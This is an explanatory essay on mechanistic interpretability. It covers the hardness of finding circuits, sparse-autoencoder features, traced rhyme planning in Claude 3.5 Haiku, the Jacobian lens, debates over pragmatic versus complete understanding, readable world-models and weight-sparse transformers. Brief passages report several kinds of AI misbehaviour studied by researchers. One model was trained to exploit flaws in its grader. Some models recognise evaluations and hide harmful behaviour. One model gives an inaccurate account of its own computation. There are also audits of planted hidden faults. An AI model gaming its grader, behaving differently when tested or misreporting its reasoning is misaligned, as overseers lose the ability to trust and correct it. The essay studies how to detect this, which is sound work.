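A researcher can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding one is much harder. A network with 100 neurons contains about 17 trillion sets of ten, and a network with 1,000 neurons contains about 15 billion times as many. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all cases of such a problem in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of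 the problem's size.

The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or we look only for small circuits. If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as is commonly believed, then no fast method can guarantee finding even a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

The problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, since 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits sometimes match the network on researchers' test data but not on other data.

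### What the hardness results imply

These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every network, including networks designed to be difficult. Trained networks might have some structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far count against it, because automated methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't behave like the network. They also suggest translating the single-input problem into one of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, which is also NP-complete but which existing programs handle reasonably well.

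The theorems don't support Sutton's claim about the world, because they apply to networks regardless of what they learned from. They also concern a specific kind of explanation. Nanda and colleagues' explanation of how a network does modular addition, for example, describes a pattern that hundreds of neurons follow, which is easier to understand than a list of ten unrelated neurons.

Some useful questions about a network are provably easy to answer. For example, a researcher can quickly find a circuit that reproduces the output for one input, along with at least one neuron essential to that circuit. A researcher can do this by switching off the network's neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons still on just before the change form the circuit, and the last neuron switched off is the essential one. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may contain many neurons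 that contribute nothing. A well-known automated method from 2023 works in a similar way, which may explain why it sometimes gives interesting results and sometimes finds circuits that are too large.

It is also easy to find neurons that respond to a concept. A researcher runs the street network on a set of pictures with pedestrians and a set without, then picks out every neuron whose activation is above some threshold for all of the first set and below it for all of the second. It is manageable, too, to check whether a behaviour survives damage to a small group of neurons, because a group of 20 has about a million subsets, however large the rest of the network is.

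### Features outside the dictionary

Researchers who study language models mostly work with features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. The features only approximate the model's activity, so an explanation based on them leaves out anything the model does with the remainder, which researchers call the error.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He believes even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million would be at most about 3% of the total. The billion is a guess, and the percentage is a poor measure of how much of the model's behaviour the known features explain, because common features matter more often than rare ones.

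The quanta hypothesis gives a rough idea of how the error might shrink as dictionaries grow. If features become rarer at the same rate as the skills in the earlier example, the remaining error is proportional to 1/n^0.25, and a dictionary of a billion features would still have about 42% of the error of one with 30 million. This assumes that a larger dictionary adds the most useful missing features first, and that the error consists entirely of such features. Some of the error may have a different form, which no dictionary of this kind would remove.

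A larger dictionary can have more features without capturing more concepts, because several features may each represent part of a single quantity. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, ten features covered the character count. The number of features is therefore a poor measure of how much a model contains or how much of it people understand.

### Tracing a rhyme

Even a complete list of features wouldn't explain how they interact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these interactions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model with 30 million features in place of the original neurons, and graphed which features influenced which others on a given prompt. They made up the differences between the two models with error terms that nobody can interpret, and copied the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

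One prompt asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. It could have improvised, choosing each word in turn and looking for a rhyme only at the end, but the graph showed a different process:

1. At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "it" become active.
2. At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, these activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
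3. The "rabbit" features influence the words in between. They activate features for comparisons, which help to produce the word "like".
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features raise the score of the word "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". They also replaced "rabbit" with "green", a feature from another poem, at different places in the text. The last word changed only when they made the replacement at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

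This is good evidence that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance and writes towards it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features, so it is unclear how often the model plans.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful cases, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, when the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, one important step changed what the attention heads attended to, which the graphs can't show.

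The work is also slow. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test the explanation. At an hour and a half each, a million prompts would take one person about 750 years of full-time work. Some of this work would be repetition, since different prompts can use the same features. For example, one feature helps the model add 36 and 59 by detecting that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The same feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of academic references. In one reference, where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number, replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

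Automation could save more time. Amodei writes that Anthropic already uses AI systems to label features and is working on ways to find circuits automatically, because it expects a model to contain millions of them. But the labels still need checking, and so do the solutions that AI agents proposed for storing facts in hand-written weights.

### Words that a model is ready to use

People can't rely on a model to explain how it reached an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The graph showed that it had estimated the sum and separately worked out its last digit, then combined the two. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which don't describe its own computation.

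A model may nevertheless be able to report some of its internal activity. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way to find this activity and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that most brain activity is unconscious and that a small part becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues looked only for a part of the model with a similar function, and took no position on whether the model has experiences.

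Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of small changes. For each layer, they measured how a small change to the activations would alter the activations in the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a table J. The lens then turns the activations h into a probability for each token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

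Here norm rescales the activations, W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the words that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to use at some point. Averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words, rather than what it is about to write in one particular text.

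In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, "nine" in later ones and then "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When the researchers swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

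Gurnee and colleagues call the readable part of the activations the J-space. It consists of combinations of a few of the lens's directions, usually no more than 25 at a time, and never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether the J-space has a special role, they split the model's representation of a concept such as rugby into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part contained only 6% to 7% of the variation, but when they swapped one concept's inside part for another's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside parts, rescaled to the same strength, had this result in only 5%. Even that effect disappeared when they stopped the change from spreading into the J-space in later layers.

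These experiments show that a small and fairly readable part of the model, the J-space, largely controls what the model reports. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. However, the researchers found the J-space by searching for directions that correspond to words, so it isn't surprising that people can read it. Its readability is no evidence that a better tool would make the other 90% or more readable.

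Another of their experiments shows that the model uses information the lens doesn't display. They gave it a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. When they asked it to continue the passage, it used the past tense correctly, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they asked instead when the events had taken place, "past" did appear, so the model made the tense available as a word only when the question required it.

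The lens has other limits. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers describe extensions, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It also doesn't show the computation that produced the words. The words can still be useful in safety tests. In a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In some evaluations, it showed "fake" or "fictional" when the model apparently recognised that it was being tested. Removing these representations sometimes revealed harmful behaviour.

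Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the paper was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to a review than to an independent replication.

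### Is complete understanding the right aim?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that researchers should not expect to explain models from the bottom up. It regards a model as a complex system, with weak, non-linear connections between a huge number of components. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

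Their most specific argument is that an advanced model is too large to explain as briefly as people want. Its weights fill terabytes, and people want an explanation of about a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

The argument about length is convincing if the goal is a paragraph that covers everything a model does. But a long explanation can still be usable, like the railway timetable, and a short one can be enough to explain a single answer, as with the rhyme. The point about unusual cases is stronger, as the street network's exception for a single junction illustrates.

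Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record and conclude that its returns so far have been "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network's decision, looked convincing until a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when some of the network's layers contained random numbers. DeepMind researchers spent months studying a model with 70 billion parameters and found neurons that seemed responsible for one task, but the explanation became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly.

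*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* calls such verdicts unfair and lists cases in which the research led to better models. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new method of examining image classifiers to find one that outperformed all others at the time. Partial understanding can therefore be useful, but these cases aren't evidence that anyone is close to understanding a whole model.

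Hendrycks and Hiscott think representations can be read to some extent. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to control traits such as honesty, as other researchers do with persona vectors. They are in effect assuming that a coarse-grained description of a model will be accurate enough. They are persuaded by control over a model's behaviour and by findings that still hold when the data or the task changes.

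Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also lowered its aims, for more practical reasons. In 2025, it moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a safety goal, and starts with the simplest methods: prompting, probes, steering or reading the model's written reasoning. It develops a new method only if these fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had earlier worked out how a network adds modulo 113. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nanda now considers his most ambitious hopes for the field probably dead. Nanda told Wiblin that probes work, though he called them a "really boring technique".

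For this team, the best evidence is an improvement over a simple method on a task that matters. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple steering also worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is in a test.

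*The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls this approach "quietly broken" because it keeps the tools of interpretability but judges them by a chosen measure of performance. The worry is reasonable, since a probe that detects harmful requests may rely on features that happen to accompany them in the test data, and we couldn't tell this from its score. But an elaborate explanation can also fail on new data, as the DeepMind study of the larger model found, so both kinds of work need tests under changed conditions.

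Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, still wants to understand networks completely. His goal is the explanation itself, so a better score on a safety task would not be enough for him. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. As evidence of progress, he cites circuits that are becoming simpler while still passing strict tests of whether they match the network. Some come from his own team's weight-sparse transformers, which are language models trained with most of their connections set to zero.

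Lindsey and colleagues compare language models to living organisms, which are extremely intricate even though the basic principles of evolution are simple. They think simple training algorithms likewise produce intricate models. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even when the model responded to fairly simple prompts. But biologists learned a great deal from the microscope without a complete account of any organism, and Lindsey and colleagues judge their own method the same way, by the discoveries it makes possible. By this standard, a single well-tested mechanism counts as progress, but the standard doesn't indicate how many more remain to be found.

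Amodei is more optimistic, and his practical test is more demanding. He wants the equivalent of a brain scan that would probably detect a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to lie or seek power. In 2025, he expected interpretability to get there within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He cites an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a hidden fault and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

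An exercise of this kind has a known right answer, so it tests a method better than judging whether an explanation sounds plausible. But it covers only faults that someone thought to plant, and the investigators knew there was something to find. In an ordinary audit, nobody knows whether there is a fault, so finding nothing could mean that the model is safe or that the method missed a problem. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their own method would be quite likely to miss one.

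## Can a world-model be built to be understandable from the start?

Researchers who audit a finished network have to work with whatever training produced. Engineers might avoid that difficulty by building a system whose knowledge people can read from the start. Those who propose this today want the system to learn its knowledge in a readable form, rather than have people write it in by hand, as the builders of expert systems did in the 1980s. Sutton's advice to build in only the methods of learning therefore doesn't rule out their approach.

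### Readable code, unreadable contents

Johannes C. Mayer, who leads a project on algorithms that model the world, wants people to design the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of growing them through training. His modelling procedure would ideally have no unlabelled parameters (numbers whose purpose nobody can state), though the world-model it built would still have a great many. Even so, Mayer expects that someone who understood the procedure could guarantee certain properties of the world-model, such as that it doesn't contain a dangerous simulated mind.

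Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replied in an online exchange that machine learning already works this way. A system has a store of information, an algorithm that updates it and another that uses it. In a language model, these are the weights, the training procedure and the calculation that turns a prompt into a prediction. People wrote the code for both algorithms and chose the format of the store, so only the store's contents are obscure. Byrnes is right about this, and Lillicrap and Kording made much the same point.

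Readable learning code can still guarantee some properties of the learned world-model, as the design of an equivariant network guarantees how it handles rotations. Engineers can guarantee this because they can define a rotation exactly. Nobody has a comparable definition of a dangerous mind, or of the difference between advising a person and manipulating one, a distinction Byrnes considers extremely important for safety. He expects such distinctions to have little to do with the format of a system's knowledge. Mayer's guarantees are therefore plausible for exactly defined properties, but those may not be the properties people most want to guarantee.

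A participant in a related discussion gave another reason to restrict how a system is built, which is that even simple procedures can be hard to analyse. One such procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Every number anyone has tried eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved that all numbers do. A large learned program might contain many puzzles like this, which could make it hopeless to prove anything about the program. Builders could avoid the puzzles by allowing only constructions that are easy to analyse, though a system with such limits might not be able to learn as much.

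Byrnes also argued that a different format would barely help. He compared an image classifier with 100 million weights to a Python program that does the same job in five million lines, with a million nonsensically named variables. He thought the program would be only slightly less obscure. Mayer answered that even a rule such as "entity 92852384 implies entity 8593483" would be a lot of progress, because people would at least see how the knowledge was structured. He added that other software could then rewrite the program more clearly. Byrnes doubted that rewriting would make it much clearer, since an algorithm that captures a complex visual world can't be arbitrarily simple.

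Whether people can understand a world-model written as code depends less on the number of lines than on how entangled they are. Writing it in Python doesn't by itself make it understandable, because a Python program can contain a network's weights as a long list.

### Names do much of the work

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth made the related claim that models based on logic, probability or causality are not much easier to interpret than neural networks. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects rainfall and sprinkler use, and either of these can wet the pavement, which makes it slippery.

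The diagram is easy to read largely because its items are labeled in English. If the labels were numbers, it would show only that item 4 depends on items 2 and 3. A system that learned its own diagram from camera pictures would produce unnamed items, and researchers would have to discover that one of them meant rain, just as they do with a network's features. Even so, the arrows would show which items have no direct effect on which others, which is rarely as clear from a network's weights. Byrnes thought Wentworth's point was true and important but the title was too strong.

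Another commenter's counter-examples were the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan (which computes how light makes a scene look) and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Each is a large symbolic model of part of the world. The commenter considered them far more interpretable and useful than learned networks, even if no single person can understand the whole of any one of them. The reply was that these examples don't show whether a model with human-level general abilities could be readable.

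These programs show that a model can be large and readable, but people wrote them, and they mostly contain general rules. RenderMan can calculate how light bounces off a tyre, but an artist has to decide that the tyre is black. A general world-model would also need millions of facts like the colour of tyres. The commenter accepted that automatic methods for writing such programs were "only in [their] infancy".

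### Does a good learner end up as noise?

In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth argues that people could write a fairly short, readable algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it "looks like noise". He calls the essay intuitive speculation and gives several reasons. Neural networks become very complicated as they learn, although their training algorithms are simple. Legg's theorem implies that powerful predictors must be long. Learning is partly compression, and fully compressed data looks random because it has no patterns left to remove.

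His remaining reason is Blum's speedup theorem, which proves that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. A commenter explained that the problem requires running many other programs for an extremely long time, and that a faster solution replaces some of those runs with a stored table of results. Faster and faster solutions therefore contain more and more separate facts. But mathematicians constructed these problems to have this property, so the theorem doesn't show that driving or conversation is similar.

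The argument from compression is weaker than it sounds, because how far something can be compressed doesn't determine whether people can read it. An encrypted copy of Wikipedia can in principle be compressed about as far as the original, but people can't read it. Wyeth himself says the noise would be executable "to the right machine".

Another commenter on the essay reached a similar conclusion from the complexity of the world. Nobody would write everything an AI system needs to know, such as "tyres are usually black", into its source code, so the code must define an algorithm that learns such facts. People might still hope for an algorithm that stores its concepts, even a billion of them, in a known format.

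### Compressing the world into Python

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda*, published in September 2025, proposes building an understandable world-model by compressing a large and varied set of data as far as possible, with length measured in a language that people can read, such as Python. As in the calculation of epiplexity, the total length includes both the program's definitions and the data written in terms of them, so a definition is worth including only if it shortens the data by more than its own length.

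Modular addition shows why this might favour readable definitions. A table of the answers for all 12,769 pairs of numbers below 113 takes about 87,000 bits. The Python expression (a+b)%113 generates the whole table in nine characters, or 72 bits. The wave method that networks learn would take several times as many characters, and a network's weights would take far more. Mayer used the same task to argue that a plain program is easier to understand than what a network learns. Byrnes objected that the task was unrepresentative, because the one-line program has no unlabelled parameters and he doesn't believe any system could handle the real world without them.

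Python might also be a poor language for describing the world. In that case, the shortest program would first define a better language and then write everything else in it. The additional cost has a limit:

shortest length in Python ≤ shortest length in the other language + length of an interpreter for it, written in Python.

Ruthenis expects the definition of this other language to be readable too. Defining its concepts with a neural network would mean listing every weight, which would add to the total length. If the world is well-abstracting, as he believes, a chain of short definitions should add less. A reader could pick any part of the program, trace its terms back to plain Python, and then work forward one term at a time. He compares this to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

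This argument depends heavily on the assumption about the world. If "dog" has no short definition, the shortest one available may be a long list of numbers, and the program would contain a network after all. The shortest code is also often not the clearest. Programmers who compete to write very short programs use obscure tricks, and Ruthenis expects some of this "code-golfing" but hopes practical adjustments could reduce it. The definitions would also have no names, so readers would face Wentworth's problem with the diagram, though they could at least see what each definition was made of.

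Finding such a program may be harder than reading it. Ruthenis argues that requiring a readable language adds only a fixed amount to the program's length, the length of the interpreter. But this limits only the program's length, not the time needed to find it, and no general method can find the shortest program for arbitrary data. He also points out that human brains build world-models of this kind with reasonable resources. This is some evidence that the search is feasible, although brains don't express their knowledge in a readable programming language.

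Only the output of Ruthenis's process has to be symbolic. He doesn't want the process to learn by adjusting symbolic programs. He thinks earlier symbolic systems failed because it is hard to search through such programs step by step, and that any attempt to make the search easier leads to something like a neural network. He leaves open how the process would reach a symbolic output.

### Three missing parts

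He divides the work into three problems:

1. Abstraction-learning. Given many low-level variables, such as the molecules of a cell, find the functions that turn them into a high-level one, such as the state of the cell. Ruthenis would sort information into what only one variable carries, what several variables repeat, and what appears only in combination. For example, neither of two coins alone shows whether they match. He considers the theory well developed.
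2. "Truesight". Recognise a familiar thing when it appears in different variables. In the Game of Life, a pattern called a glider moves across the grid, so no fixed set of cells represents it. Similarly, the same cells in a person's eye respond to a tree one moment and a bus the next. Ruthenis had a conceptual account of this problem but had not formalised it.
3. Dataset-assembly. Learning an abstraction requires many examples of the same thing, but collecting them requires recognising the thing, which requires the abstraction. He had only preliminary ideas about how to break this circle.

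He did not claim to have a working algorithm for any of them, but thought the whole project might take three to five years.

A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that fit data, thought the plan would need a revolution in the field. Researchers had used neural methods and layered representations there for years, so the commenter couldn't see what advantage Ruthenis had. Ruthenis replied that before cars, travelling at 120 km/h would have seemed to require a revolution in horse-breeding. New tools do sometimes make a hard problem easy, but he offered to explain his reasons for optimism only in private, so outsiders can't judge whether he has such tools.

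A commenter also objected that there is no limit to what a system could learn about the wrinkles in shirts, so it needs goals to decide what is worth learning. This resembles Sutton's claim that the world's complexity is endless. Ruthenis answered that people could choose data about the one phenomenon they wanted to understand. A world-model could also store parts and combine them on request, just as a person can imagine a triangular lightbulb without having stored the idea in advance. This would reduce how much the system has to store, but people would have to supply the goals.

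### Writing the rules of a survival game

Researchers have built world-models out of readable code for small artificial worlds. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, tested a system called OneLife on their own version of Crafter, a game in which a player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies. Chance affects much of what happens. The system learns in three steps:

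1. A language model plays a single game. Its instructions are to discover as many of the rules as possible, with no score or goal from the game.
2. OneLife proposes many small laws to explain what happened, each a short piece of code with a condition and an effect. One law might apply only when a zombie is present and predict only where it moves next.
3. It gives each law a weight and adjusts the weights until the combined predictions fit the recorded game as well as possible.

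For each quantity, such as a zombie's position, the system multiplies the predictions of the laws that apply:

P(outcome) ∝ product over those laws of (probability the law gives the outcome)^weight.

Suppose only one law applies, and it gives an 80% chance that the zombie moves left and a 20% chance that it moves right. A weight of 1 leaves these chances unchanged, a weight of ½ lowers the chance of moving left to 67%, and a weight of 0 makes the law irrelevant. Because each law covers little, training can reduce the weight of a bad one without damaging the others, and a person can read each law separately.

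OneLife did better than its main baseline in 16 of 23 test scenarios. In each test, it had to give the true next state of the game a higher probability than several altered states that broke the rules. It ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the baseline and 8.5% for guessing. Khan and colleagues had reimplemented the baseline, an earlier method, with OneLife's own exploration and proposed laws, so the comparison mainly tested how the two methods weight the laws.

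An accuracy of 18.7% is still low, but the laws were more useful for planning. The researchers used OneLife to simulate two plans in each of three situations, and it ranked the better plan higher every time. In one situation, the plans were to fight zombies immediately or to make a sword first. OneLife overestimated the damage from the worse of these two plans, predicting 1.67 points per second when the true figure was 1.0.

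OneLife also avoids the hardest parts of Ruthenis's plan. It receives the game's state as a structured list that already names the zombies, trees and tools, with no hidden variables, so it doesn't have to find objects in a picture or decide which concepts to use. The language model may also have learned in training how such games usually work. The experiment shows that a system can write readable rules about objects that people have already labelled, but it doesn't test whether a system can discover the objects itself.

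### Language models with most connections removed

Researchers can also keep the neural network but train it under a constraint that makes it easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

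To measure how readable the models were, the researchers used 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well when everything else in the network was held at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

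One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The full circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and nine connections.

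Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high average means that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, and it suggests that findings from a sparse model can sometimes apply to an ordinary one.

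These were favourable cases, because the researchers chose three tasks that seemed simple and spent about a day on each circuit. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, only nine of which matter for the task. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and parts left out of the short description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

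*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) comes closer to testing Byrnes's comparison between weights and lines of code. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. Single weights can therefore be more like readable lines of code if training leaves few enough of them, though the models tested are small.

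The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce the difference but probably not eliminate it, because today's chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the non-zero weights in a sparse model are scattered. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones.

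When the researchers made a model larger but kept the same number of non-zero weights, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size also made the circuits smaller, but the model predicted code worse. So far, the researchers have had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Gao and colleagues have also tried to explain an existing ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. They suggest training such a companion only on a narrow but important kind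 of behaviour, such as deception, because this would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole frontier model. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", and results from tasks with two possible answers can't rule that out.
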